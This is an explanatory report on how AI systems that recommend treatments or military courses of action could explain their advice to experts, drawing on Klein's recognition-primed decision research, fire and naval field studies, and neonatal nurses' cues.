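# What experts need from explanations of an AI's strategic recommendations

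## What a strategic recommendation is and what an explanation of it is for

A strategic recommendation is a proposed course of action whose value depends on how a situation, and often other people, will respond over time. Staff officers make such recommendations to commanders, and junior doctors make them to senior doctors. AI systems now make them too, for treating patients in intensive care, planning air operations and choosing chess moves. The person who receives a recommendation is usually responsible for the outcome and may want a reason before acting on it. Explainable AI, the field that tries to supply such reasons, did much of its early work on simpler outputs, such as image labels, and explanations that help someone check a label may not help them check a plan.

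An expert here is someone who has handled many real cases of the kind in question and could decide this one without the AI. An intensive-care consultant and an experienced air battle manager are both experts in this sense, even without any knowledge of machine learning. Experts already have their own judgment of the case, often formed quickly, when they consider the AI's recommendation. According to the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, they recognise a familiar kind of situation, think of one fitting action and imagine how it would go.

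An explanation is information that helps a particular person understand why the system proposed an action, or why the action would be a good one. These reasons can differ. For example, "The model gave most weight to the blood pressure" describes how the program produced its recommendation. "More fluid would end up in the lungs" is a claim about the patient, which could be true even if it played no part in the program's calculation.

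### An invented patient

The following case is invented, and so is the system in it.

A 68-year-old with pneumonia has gone into septic shock. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's disordered response to an infection, and in septic shock blood pressure falls so low that the organs don't get enough blood. The patient also has a history of heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Doctors have already given 2 litres of fluid through a vein to increase blood volume. Mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, is 58 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), below the usual target of 65. The patient's need for oxygen is rising. The system recommends norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, and no more fluid.

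Half of this advice is close to routine. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend an initial target of 65 mmHg and suggest 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older, so 58 is too low by either standard. Norepinephrine is still the first choice among vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure in this way, although Guideline Central (2026) notes that the panel has weakened its wording from "recommend" to "suggest".

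A doctor might balk at the other half of the recommendation, which is to give no more fluid. The same guideline suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, according to UMEM Educational Pearls, a set of teaching notes for emergency physicians. That comes to at least 2 litres for someone who weighs about 67 kg. The rising need for oxygen could mean that the pneumonia is getting worse, or that fluid is backing up into the lungs because of a weak heart. The doctor also couldn't simply look up how much fluid to give before turning to a vasopressor. Peake and Macdonald (2026) gave uncertainty on that point as the reason for ARISE FLUIDS, a trial of the two approaches in emergency departments.

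### Recommendation, classification and risk score

One program could read this patient's chest X-ray and return "pneumonia", another could return the patient's probability of dying in hospital, and a third could return "norepinephrine, no more fluid".

The X-ray label is a classification. It is already right or wrong, whatever anybody does next, and further tests can often show which. The probability of death is a risk score, a forecast that helps the doctor judge how worried to be. It doesn't settle what to do, since another litre of fluid could help one high-risk patient and harm another. The recommendation involves comparing possible futures, and the doctor will see only one of them. If the patient recovers on norepinephrine, nobody learns what the extra litre would have done.

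Military writers similarly distinguish describing a situation from deciding what to do about it. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes the established arrangement in defence, in which a classifier identifies a target, a second program estimates its position, and a human operator combines the outputs and decides on a course of action. The paper proposes that software do part of the operator's job. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates programs that turn raw intelligence into a picture of the situation from programs that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action.

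In war, an enemy commander who notices a flanking move will respond to it, whereas a tumour does not change when a radiologist labels it. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, point out that a plan depends heavily on the planners' forecast of what the enemy will do, and that a wrong forecast can make an otherwise sound plan fail.

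### Systems that recommend courses of action in 2026

Learned treatment policies are the closest real relatives of the invented system. A policy in this sense is a rule that assigns an action to each state a patient might be in, and a program works it out from the records of past patients. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, built one for a neighbouring decision: when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for a patient already on norepinephrine. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program searches for the rule that earns the most reward over time. Their records covered 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour of each patient's stay appears as 14 changing measurements, and the only choice is to start vasopressin or not. The reward combines survival with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose,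 an organ-failure score and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. If *r*₁ is the reward in the first hour, *r*₂ in the second and so on, the program looks for the rule with the highest expected value of

*r*₁ + 0.99 *r*₂ + 0.99² *r*₃ + …

With a factor of 0.99 per hour, a result five days away still counts for about 30% of its full weight. The calculation therefore depends on when each result occurs.

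In records of 10,217 patients from other hospitals, the resulting rule called for vasopressin in 87% of cases, while the clinicians had started it in 31%. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the clinicians' decisions matched the rule. That is encouraging, but patients whose care matched the rule may have differed from the rest in ways the records don't show. A doctor who uses vasopressin as sparingly as those clinicians did would get many recommendations to start it when they would not have, and would have good reason to ask why.

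Military course-of-action generators do for a staff officer roughly what a treatment policy does for a doctor. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes a two-week wargame in May 2026 in which the US Air Force tried out a chain of such tools. One tool identified and sorted what was out there, another matched available forces to it, and a third generated several courses of action. A participating air battle manager said that one tasking used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes per tasking, including any time spent on an explanation.

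DASH 3, an earlier experiment in the series, was held in 2025. In an official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the best system scored 97% for "viability and tactical validity", against 48% for courses of action that people took about 19 minutes to produce. These are the Air Force's own figures, and they compare the best machine with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, said that the team had seen no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted that statement with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. One DASH 3 operator described some outputs as "about 80% solutions". An officer who receives one of those needs to find the part that falls short, and subtle errors are the hardest to find by looking at the plan alone.

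Game engines are the oldest and clearest example of AI that gives strategic recommendations. Stockfish, a free chess program, returns a move, a score for the position and the sequence of best replies it has calculated. It plays far better than any human, and even a grandmaster can fail to see the point of its move. A player can check the recommendation by going back to the position and trying a different move, which is not possible in medicine.

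Language models are the newest kind. Park and colleagues report that the US military has integrated Claude, Anthropic's language model, into its Maven Smart System, where it helps to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. Such a model can write reasons as fluently as recommendations. Other designers use a language model only for the reasons. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a system in which a reinforcement-learning program chooses the treatment and a separate language model writes the justification, so the doctor reads reasons from a program that did not make the choice.

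### Four purposes of explanation

Suppose that the invented system has given its advice, and four people ask why.

The doctor at the bedside has to decide on the case at hand, so a useful explanation lets the doctor follow, change or reject the advice within minutes. Braga and colleagues likewise argue that the justification given in a command post should let commanders use their own judgment to validate or reject a suggestion.

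A colleague who has used the system for a month wants to learn how it behaves, including when it tends to recommend stopping fluid and for which patients it makes mistakes. A developer looking for faults wants to know whether the program relies on an accident of record-keeping, such as nurses measuring the sickest patients more often. If the patient dies, a review board will want an account of the decision, including the data the system had at the time and the name of whoever approved the treatment.

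An explanation that serves one of these people can be useless to another. The developer may want the contribution of every input, which a feature attribution provides, but the doctor has no time to read them all. The review board needs a complete record and can wait weeks for it. This report covers explanations that help someone decide on the case at hand. These include explanations of how a system behaves in general when they help with that decision, as they often do. Appropriate reliance means following a recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and a doctor who knows where a system tends to fail is better able to reject its wrong recommendations.

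A person's current purpose is a better guide to what they need from an explanation than a rule based on job title, such as debugging for developers and audit trails for regulators. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, review several schemes based on job title and find most of them speculative. Of the 18 professionals they interviewed, all but two had worked in more than one role.

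### How people explain, and what professionals ask for

In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) examined 73 recorded cases of people explaining things to each other, and were mainly interested in those about complex systems and technologies. They developed two models of the process. In local explaining, someone accounts for a surprising act, such as something a device just did. In global explaining, someone sets out how the device works. Both, in their view, require the explainer to take account of what the learner already knows and to find out whether the learner is satisfied, but a statement on a screen does neither.

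The sepsis advice needs a local explanation, at least if it surprises the doctor. A doctor who was about to stop fluid anyway may need none. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*, identify surprise as one of the main triggers for wanting an explanation, and doubt that reasons should be displayed permanently. They add that the line between local and global explanations blurs in practice. In many of the cases, people explaining how something works used a specific example, and people explaining a specific action included a generalisation. For example, "It stops fluid here because the heart is weak" explains the advice for this patient and suggests what the system would advise for others with weak hearts.

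There is little direct evidence on which of the two helps more. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) cites one comparison, by Alam in 2020, in which local justifications made people more satisfied with decisions at the time, while global explanations affected how well they thought they understood the system at the end. Both results concern how people felt, so they don't show whether either kind of explanation led to better decisions.

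Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 mid-career or senior people with direct experience of AI or autonomous systems, among them former military personnel and government scientists. The interviews averaged 23 minutes, and the researchers used them to write a "playbook" of what people in different roles want explained. Only about half of the interviewees wanted explanations, and better ones, though the researchers had expected all of them to.

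More often, the interviewees wanted to know what data the developers had trained the system on, what biases that data carried, and whether it matched the situation at hand. The vasopressin study shows why a clinician might care. Its records did not include the source of the infection, so its rule takes no account of something that any doctor treating sepsis asks about early. Interviewees also wanted to know how a system fails and misleads, and to see it handle cases at the edge of its competence. Many preferred to find out for themselves rather than read a prepared text. One, who had to brief commanders but could say only "I do not really know how this answer came out", would change one input at a time and watch what happened to the output. Others asked the engineers.

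Most of the interviewees' comments were about how a system works, and few were about why it had made a particular decision. This is weaker evidence against concentrating on the case at hand than it seems, because the interviewers asked mostly about how AI systems work, and the interviewees had no decision in front of them. Only four of the 18 described themselves as end-users, and none of the four had that as their main current role. The study is better evidence about what people want while they are getting to know a system or deciding whether to buy one. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller worked on both the interviews and the 73 cases, so the two studies are not independent.

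The doctor with a patient at 58 mmHg cannot consult the engineers and has no time to try different inputs. But the doctor can judge the patient's condition from years of treating others, and the advice to stop fluid will either agree with that judgment or conflict with it.

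## How experienced commanders and clinicians size up a situation

Much of what psychologists know about how experts form their own quick view of a case began with interviews of fire officers.

The standard theory of decision making describes a slow procedure in which a decision maker lists the options, scores each one on everything that matters, such as cost and risk, and picks the one with the best total. In 1985 Gary Klein and two colleagues set out to learn, for the US Army, how this procedure changes when people have only seconds to decide. They guessed that the officer in charge at a fire would save time by comparing just two options, which they thought was a radical hypothesis. But the officers said that they hardly ever compared options, and often did not feel that they were making decisions at all.

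*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) proposed the recognition-primed decision model, one of the best-known accounts of how experienced people decide on the job. It has rivals, and Raanan Lipshitz compares nine such models in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993).

### What recognition gives an expert

According to the model in Klein's *Naturalistic Decision Making* (1993), an expert who recognises a situation as a familiar kind learns four things at once: relevant cues, expectancies, feasible goals and a typical action. A cue is an observable sign that an expert uses, in context, to identify the kind of situation. An expectancy is what should happen next, and by when, if the expert has identified the situation correctly.

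Suppose a consultant looks at the invented patient and recognises septic shock in someone whose heart can't handle more fluid. The consultant now knows to watch signs such as swollen neck veins and the rising need for oxygen, and knows which numbers on the monitor can wait. A sensible goal is to raise the blood pressure without flooding the lungs, and norepinephrine is the usual way to do it. The consultant expects the pressure to start rising within minutes on the drug, and expects another half-litre of fluid to make breathing harder. If the pressure doesn't rise, the consultant has reason to doubt the assessment of the situation as well as the dose.

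Most of the skill is in recognising the situation. Anybody can learn the rule "if the roof is about to collapse, get out", as Klein and colleagues point out, but it takes expertise to know when a roof is about to collapse.

### Matching, diagnosing and checking

The model has three variants, and they differ in how much thinking comes between seeing the situation and acting on it.

In a simple match, the expert recognises the situation and takes the typical action. One commander had begun to walk round a burning factory, as officers normally do before committing their crews, when he saw fire burning through a wall. He ordered hoses onto it at once, before finishing the walk. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, suggests that simple matches are probably the most common kind of decision. He counts them as decisions because someone less experienced might reasonably have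 done something else.

Sometimes experts can't tell what kind of situation they are facing, or events don't match their expectations and cast doubt on an earlier judgment. They then have to diagnose the situation. They can compare its features with those of familiar kinds of situations, or they can use story building, which means assembling conflicting or incomplete evidence into a causal account of what is going on.

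Klein illustrates story building with an incident from 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war. A US Navy cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began to circle the end of their runway, coming closer each time. They switched on their search radars. Then the leader locked onto one of the two ships with its fire-control radar, which a pilot uses just before launching a missile. The cruiser's commander would have been justified in shooting.

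The commander tried to imagine a pilot who meant to attack and would behave like this, and he couldn't. Such a pilot would not fly around in plain view or leave the radars on while heading away from the ships, especially since the Iranians had trouble maintaining their radars and used them as little as possible. A pilot who only wanted to harass the Americans might do all of it. The commander concluded that this was harassment, which left him little to decide. He sent radio warnings, broke the radar lock and told his crew to watch for the swerve a fighter makes after releasing a missile. He also fixed the range at which he would fire, in case he was wrong. The F-4s eventually flew off.

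In the remaining variant, the expert understands the situation well enough but is not sure that the typical action will work. The expert checks it by mental simulation, imagining the action step by step. An expert who finds no flaw carries out the action. Otherwise, the expert tries to repair it and turns to the next most typical action only if the repair fails.

One of the fire officers did this on a highway overpass. A woman had jumped and was hanging, semi-conscious and face down, across a metal support for a sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The officer first considered the standard rescue harness, which straps on from the front. When he imagined turning her over to fit it, he saw that this would endanger her and his crew. Fastening it from behind would strain her back. He then considered a type of strap, but it had the same drawback, and he couldn't find another way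 to use it that was simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which is easy to attach from behind, and he sent for it. All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options with each other.

An expert who works like this stops looking after finding an action that is good enough. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, as opposed to optimising. The model goes further by explaining why the first idea is often good enough.

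### The critical decision method

The critical decision method grew out of the interviews in which the fire officers told these stories. An interviewer takes an expert back through a real, difficult incident to find out what the expert noticed, expected and decided at each point. Klein's team adapted the method from the critical incident technique that John Flanagan published in 1954.

In the fireground study, each officer chose an incident that had tested him as a commander and told it from beginning to end. The interviewer then went back over the story to build a timeline of what happened and what the officer could see or knew at each moment. This cleared up inconsistencies and helped the officer remember. After that, the interviewer asked about each decision in turn, including what else the officer could have done, how he chose, how long it took, which cues he used, and how much experience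 someone would need to read those cues. An interview lasted about two hours, and turning it into data took another three to seven.

The interviewers asked what the officer was seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment, because people readily invent reasons when simply asked "why did you do that?" They looked first for rules, calculations and comparisons, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none.

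A later study of forest fires shows how the questions can bring out expectancies as well as cues. The interviewers asked commanders what they had feared would happen if they didn't step in, and which features of the situation made them expect it. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, report that every commander answered readily.

### What three field studies counted

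The 26 officers in the fireground study came from seven fire departments. They had served for an average of 23 years, and all had served for at least 12. They described 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The researchers identified 156 decision points in these incidents, or moments when the officer could have done something else.

At 127 of them, or 81%, the officer had matched the situation to a prototype, a general picture of one kind of fire formed from many similar ones. In three of these cases, the officer recalled a particular past event. One officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another that had fallen off, and ordered the crowd to move back. The researchers had expected many more such analogies. They concluded that after an officer has seen hundreds of house fires, the individual fires merge in memory.

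Officers compared options at 18 decision points, just under 12% of the total. At the remaining 11 they had to invent something to do. Even the comparisons were brief and usually depended on one consideration. One officer had to get somebody into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and he chose a ladder over what was left of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Another, worried about a gas leak, decided not to break into an empty house because he knew the public thought of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons".

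Urban fires favour quick decisions, and 78% of the decisions studied took less than a minute. To study a setting with more time and more people to consult, Taynor and colleagues had two observers spend eight days with the teams commanding about 4,000 people fighting a group of forest fires. The researchers analysed 110 decision points from 17 decision makers, whose median experience was 24 years. Among the decisions with comparable times, the median time was between five minutes and an hour. The commanders rarely saw the fire for themselves, and 88% of their decisions depended on something another person had told them.

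The commanders compared options at 45% of the decision points. At 51% they used recognition throughout, both to judge the situation and to choose the action. That is lower than the 81% in the fireground study, partly because the coding changed. The earlier scheme counted a decision as recognition if the action came to mind without comparison, even if the officer had first weighed rival explanations of the fire. The newer scheme left out decisions where the person had weighed rival explanations, and it counted a decision as a comparison if any comparing took place. Still, commanders who had more time and more colleagues seem to have compared options much more often.

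How often the commanders compared options also depended on the subject of the decision. They did so for 38% of decisions within their own job, such as where to build a line to stop the fire, and for 61% of those that involved dealing with people or another part of the organisation. Taynor and colleagues attribute this difference to experience, since the commanders had spent their careers fighting fires and had less practice at running an organisation. That may be right, but even an experienced person has reason to compare options when a decision affects several parties with different priorities.

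In the naval study, *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced personnel from AEGIS cruisers, warships built around a system for tracking and shooting down aircraft and missiles. The interviews covered 14 incidents and 183 decisions. More than half of the decisions (103) were situation assessments, which are judgments about what is happening rather than what to do. The crews made all 103 by matching features or building stories. They generated 95% of their options for action through recognition, and compared several options in 5% of the decisions.

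Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), who used this research to design a decision aid, give different figures for AEGIS crews in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*. They cite 87% for feature matching and 12% for story building in situation assessment, and 94% and 6% for actions. The figures may differ partly because each group counted different things, since Morrison and colleagues give the first pair as shares of "information transactions", not of decisions. Their 94% refers to recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a ship may use force. Some of what is counted as recognition on a cruiser is therefore knowledge of written rules. The fireground researchers, by contrast, looked for rules that a complete novice could have applied safely and found none.

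| | Urban fires | Forest fires | AEGIS cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Klein and colleagues | Taynor and colleagues | Kaempf and colleagues |
| People | 26 | 17 | 31 |
| Decisions analysed | 156 | 110 | 183 |
| Compared options | under 12% | 45% | 5% of decisions about actions |

### Doctors: scripts and hypotheses

None of these three studies includes a doctor. Research on medical reasoning has mostly been about diagnosis, and it offers two accounts in addition to the recognition-primed model.

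Clinicians size up a case partly by testing hypotheses. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka found in 1978 that physicians form hypotheses early and use them to decide which tests to order, although they are taught to suspend judgment until the results are in. Klein, who reports the study, likens this to mental simulation. The doctor can use a hypothesis to imagine how a disease would have developed in this patient, given their age and general health, and check whether it would have produced these symptoms.

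The other account is the illness script, a term that dates to Feltovich and Barrows in 1984. A script is a doctor's organised knowledge of how a disease typically runs. It covers who tends to get the disease, what goes wrong in the body, and which signs and symptoms follow. When an elderly patient has a history of heart failure, swollen ankles and breathlessness when lying flat, an experienced doctor can match the case to a script without reasoning from physiology.

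A script that fits straight away is very close to a simple match in Klein's model, and testing hypotheses is close to diagnosing an unclear situation. A doctor can do both within a few minutes. With the invented patient, the doctor might recognize septic shock straight away, while the rising need for oxygen fits two scripts, one for the lungs and one for the heart. The doctor would then look for a finding that separates them, perhaps with an ultrasound scan.

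Scripts and hypotheses concern diagnosis, though, while a strategic recommendation concerns what to do. The recognition-primed model covers both, but there is less evidence for it at the bedside than at fires. Klein names intensive-care nurses among the groups whose decisions fit the model, and interviews with neonatal nurses have yielded many cues. It is reasonable to infer from this work that the model applies to an intensive-care consultant choosing between fluid and norepinephrine, but no count like the fireground one supports that inference.

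### How far to trust the interviews

All three studies depend on people's accounts of their own thinking. Of the 32 fireground incidents, 13 were more than a year old when the officers described them. People can also be wrong about why they did something, even straight afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977. Someone who compared two options for half a second might not remember doing so.

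Klein and colleagues argued that officers recalling a vivid event are in a better position to report their own thinking than students guessing at their motives in a laboratory. They also pointed out that the interviewers had looked for comparisons and even suggested alternatives, but the officers firmly insisted that they had not considered them. The officers were therefore probably not just being agreeable, though they could have forgotten. The researchers themselves presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

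A weakness of the percentages is that they depend on how the researchers identified decision points. Since the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between options, the researchers often had to work out what the alternatives would have been. If an officer could think of none, they asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes they supplied the alternatives themselves. This is a fair way to find out what expertise consists of, but each decision point identified this way is almost certain to count as one without a comparison. A more thorough search for such points would therefore raise the 81%, and a stricter definition of a decision would lower it. The choice of hard incidents presumably lowered the figure, because officers would compare options even less often at ordinary fires.

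The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would code the same decision in the same way. Instead, they had colleagues read and criticise each analysis. The exception was the forest-fire study, in which two coders were compared on a sample of 18 decision points. They agreed 94% of the time on how the commander had chosen the action and 89% of the time on whether the commander had recognised the situation. Of the three studies, this one has the best-documented coding reliability, and it is also the one in which commanders compared options the most.

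Klein was an author of the fireground and forest-fire reports and helped write up the AEGIS research elsewhere, so the studies are not independent. Klein also cites work by other groups with similar findings, including studies of airline crews in simulators and of naval electronic warfare technicians. It seems well established that experienced people often act without comparing options, though the reported share of such decisions depends on the setting and on who does the counting.

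### Whether the first idea is a good one

The fireground researchers studied how officers decided and did not measure whether they decided well. On the overpass, the ladder belt turned out to be a poor choice. It was made for sturdy firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman, who was slender and limp, slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Afterwards the officer realised that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had not thought of it because firefighters no longer think of rope as a main rescue tool. A person who takes the first workable option will sometimes miss a better one, and mental simulation will not reveal a flaw that the person doesn't think to imagine.

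Chess allows a fairer test, because strong players can agree on which moves are good. In an experiment that Klein describes, 16 skilled players thought aloud about four difficult positions, and the researchers noted the first move each player mentioned in each position. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves to be playable, so about one in six first moves would have been playable if the players had picked at random. Of the 64 first moves, 41 were playable, or nearly two thirds. The players' first ideas were far better than chance, as the model predicts, but more than a third were moves that no grandmaster on the panel thought worth playing.

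Further thought can correct some mistaken first impressions. Moxley and colleagues (2012) compared chess players' first choice of move with their final one, using a chess program to score both. Deliberation helped both strong and weaker players, on easy and hard problems. This is compatible with the recognition-primed model, which allows for mental simulation, but it counts against the stronger idea that experts should stick with their first reaction. An explanation that prompts experts to think again could therefore help even very good ones, if they have time.

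In 2009, Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. Their agreement carries some weight because Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, Klein (2015) summarises their conclusion that intuition deserves trust only if it comes from repeated experience in an environment that is regular enough to learn from and gives reliable feedback. Years of service don't guarantee these conditions, and Klein acknowledges that some confident, self-proclaimed experts do no better than chance.

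A fire officer who aims water at the heart of a fire can see within about a minute whether the smoke is changing, and will fight hundreds of fires. Few generals fight more than a handful of campaigns, against enemies who adapt, and they may not learn for months whether a plan was sound. Intensive care lies between the two. A consultant sees norepinephrine change a patient's blood pressure within minutes, many times a week, but never learns what another litre of fluid would have done if it had been given. The same doctor may therefore have excellent intuition about one part of a recommendation and much weaker intuition about another, but feel equally confident about both.

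### Slow and unfamiliar decisions

One of the fireground incidents began in the middle of winter, with a wind chill of minus 40 degrees Fahrenheit, when a huge tank ruptured at an oil and gas pumping station and the oil caught fire. The flames rose more than 50 feet. The site had no water and very little foam, and other tanks seemed ready to explode. Fire companies came from six small towns, and none of them had seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, then took the third day off just to plan. The commander later said, "Our heads were like stone." The fire burned for a week.

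At this fire, the officers behaved more as the standard theory describes. They deliberated between options at 8 of the 22 decision points and invented an option at 4, for a total of 12, or 55%. (The report's text gives roughly 59%, which doesn't match its table.) In the other incidents combined, these two categories account for 17 of 134 decision points, or 13%.

Deciding on a strategic recommendation can be much more like the pumping station case than like fighting a house fire. A staff planning an air campaign has hours or days, works as a group, and may face an enemy it has never fought. If that comparison is right, the recognition-primed model describes a different kind of decision, and explanations built around it would not suit the planners who need them.

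But the pumping station fire was slow, unfamiliar and run by a committee, so it can't show which of these made the officers deliberate. Unfamiliarity seems to have mattered a great deal, because when the officers finally called in consultants who had fought fires of that size, the consultants immediately saw what was needed. The forest fires also suggest this, since their commanders had time to deliberate but still relied on recognition for just over half of their decisions.

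Some strategic decisions at the forest fires involved long deliberation, while others were quick. When one team switched from an indirect attack to a direct one, it deliberated at length about weather, terrain, available crews and what would happen if the fire broke through. When the fire crossed a certain creek, a commander thought it obvious that the strategy had to change. He made the decision after briefly running through it in his mind, although it meant massive changes for other parts of the team and a longer wait for the local community.

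There is little evidence from military planning staffs, whose work is closest to what course-of-action generators now do. Klein reports that the model accounts for between 50% and 95% of the decisions in a set of studies that includes one of brigade-level planners, but that range also covers tank platoon leaders, firefighters and design engineers. Pascual and Henderson, in *Evidence of Naturalistic Decision Making in Military Command and Control*, studied British command staff in simulated settings, and Klein counts their results as support for the model. A staff officer in an exercise has less at stake than one in a war, and may have less reason to build a careful case for the record.

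Klein thinks people are more likely to compare options when they must justify the choice to others, settle a conflict between parties, find the best option rather than a workable one, or handle a problem with many interacting parts. They are more likely to rely on recognition when they are experienced, time is short, conditions are changing, or goals are unclear. He thinks it would probably be a mistake to choose a site for nuclear waste by recognition, and equally a mistake to compare options feature by feature when an engine fails just before take-off.

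These conditions vary from one strategic recommendation to another. The advice about norepinephrine goes to an experienced person with minutes to act, while a campaign plan goes to a headquarters that must defend it to several others. Even at the headquarters, somebody has to judge what the enemy is trying to do before the staff can compare responses.

### When the action comes from somebody else

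In all of these cases the expert assessed the situation first, and the action followed from the assessment. An AI system that recommends a course of action gives the expert only the action, so the expert has to work backwards to a situation in which it would make sense.

Klein argued in 1993 that a person who chooses a course of action well knows its strengths and weaknesses and the early signs that it is failing. When experts recognise a situation, they can draw this knowledge from their memories of similar cases. When a supervisor or a computer suggests the action, this knowledge is likely to be missing, and following the suggestion can be risky. Klein suggests that decision aids may need to provide it along with their recommendations.

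The fireground team had gone further, predicting that people under time pressure would ignore a decision aid that offered options, or perform worse with it, but would perform better with an aid that helped them assess the situation. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, the most useful addition to "norepinephrine, no more fluid" is the assessment behind it, that the patient's heart is not coping with the fluid it already has. A doctor can check that against the patient's neck veins, breathing and ultrasound scan before deciding whether to follow the advice.

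## Cues: what experts notice, and how it differs from a model's inputs

Cues are the observable signs that an expert uses, in context, to recognize what kind of situation this is. The doctor who checks the neck veins, the breathing and the ultrasound scan is looking for cues. A model input is a value that a program receives, such as a mean arterial pressure of 58. All 14 hourly measurements in the vasopressin study were inputs, whether or not a doctor would have paid attention to them.

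A single input can be a cue, as a pressure of 58 is to most doctors, but many cues depend on more than one value. "The pressure hardly moved after the last half-litre" draws on two pressures, a volume of fluid and a sense of how much the pressure should have risen. *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (Klein, 2020) describes an inventory of cues from critical decision interviews that includes both informational and perceptual ones, so a laboratory result can be a cue as much as the colour of a patient's skin.

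### Warning signs in premature infants

Necrotizing enterocolitis is a disease of premature infants in which part of the bowel becomes infected and dies. In the 1990s it killed 20% to 40% of the infants who developed it. Early detection is critical, but the early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Most infants in intensive care also show each of these signs at some point.

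In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used the critical decision method to find out how nurses recognise the disease. At three hospitals, she interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses, who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care, and 5 less experienced ones, who averaged two. Each nurse described a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, and Militello also asked for cases in which they had suspected it wrongly or missed it. She divided each account wherever the nurse's assessment had changed, and recorded the cues and the nurse's level of concern at each change. There were 117 changes, just under four per incident.

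| What the nurse notices | What the nurse usually does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a growing belly, milk left in the stomach or hidden blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and looks for further signs |
| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, or more pauses in breathing | Tells a doctor or charge nurse, so that feeding can stop and a doctor can examine the infant |
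| Any late bowel sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly, no bowel sounds or visible blood in the stool | Calls the doctor immediately |

Nursing textbooks already listed the common signs, but often didn't separate early ones from late ones. The nurses knew how the signs fitted together. They could explain away almost any single sign, but they had reason to call someone when an infant had become listless and also had a growing belly and milk left in the stomach.

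Experienced nurses also judged each sign against the particular infant. When something looked out of range, they searched the chart for a harmless cause. Several of the cues are changes, which a single measurement can't show. For example, a nurse learns little from the size of an infant's belly without yesterday's measurement.

"No bowel sounds" is a cue about something missing, which is awkward to represent in a database because an empty field could mean that the bowel was silent or that nobody listened. "Look of the infant", which the nurses also mentioned, is even harder to represent, because a nurse perceives it as one thing and it has no obvious unit of measurement.

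Militello was surprised to find few differences in strategy between the two groups. She suggests that the less experienced nurses had too much experience to differ much, since all of them had been nursing for at least two years. The study included only five of them, so it could also have missed a moderate difference. *From beginner to expert*, a study of critical care nurses based on group interviews, observation and personal histories, compared four levels of skill, starting with advanced beginners. It concluded, by contrast, that nurses at different levels "literally live in different clinical worlds" and notice different things. Perhaps two years is enough to learn the signs of one disease but not to become an expert nurse. If so, competent nurses, not only the most senior, could use an explanation written in these cues.

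The interviews show which signs nurses watch for, but they don't measure how well each sign predicts the disease. Measuring that would require recording the same signs in a large group of infants, including the many who had them and stayed well.

In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a companion study on nurses who could spot life-threatening infections in premature infants before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the nurses could not at first say how they did it. When the researchers asked about specific incidents, the nurses described many cues, including some that had not appeared in any nursing or medical publication. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital later confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

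If designers build a cue-based system by asking doctors to list important features, the list will probably leave out some of the cues the doctors rely on most. The confirmation at a second hospital is valuable, but both studies came from the same research programme, by researchers around Klein.

### What StarCraft commentators point to

Opponents in a war or a game try to mislead, unlike the infections a nurse deals with. StarCraft II is a computer game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only the parts of the map near their own forces. Commentators at professional matches must work out what the players are doing and explain it as it happens.

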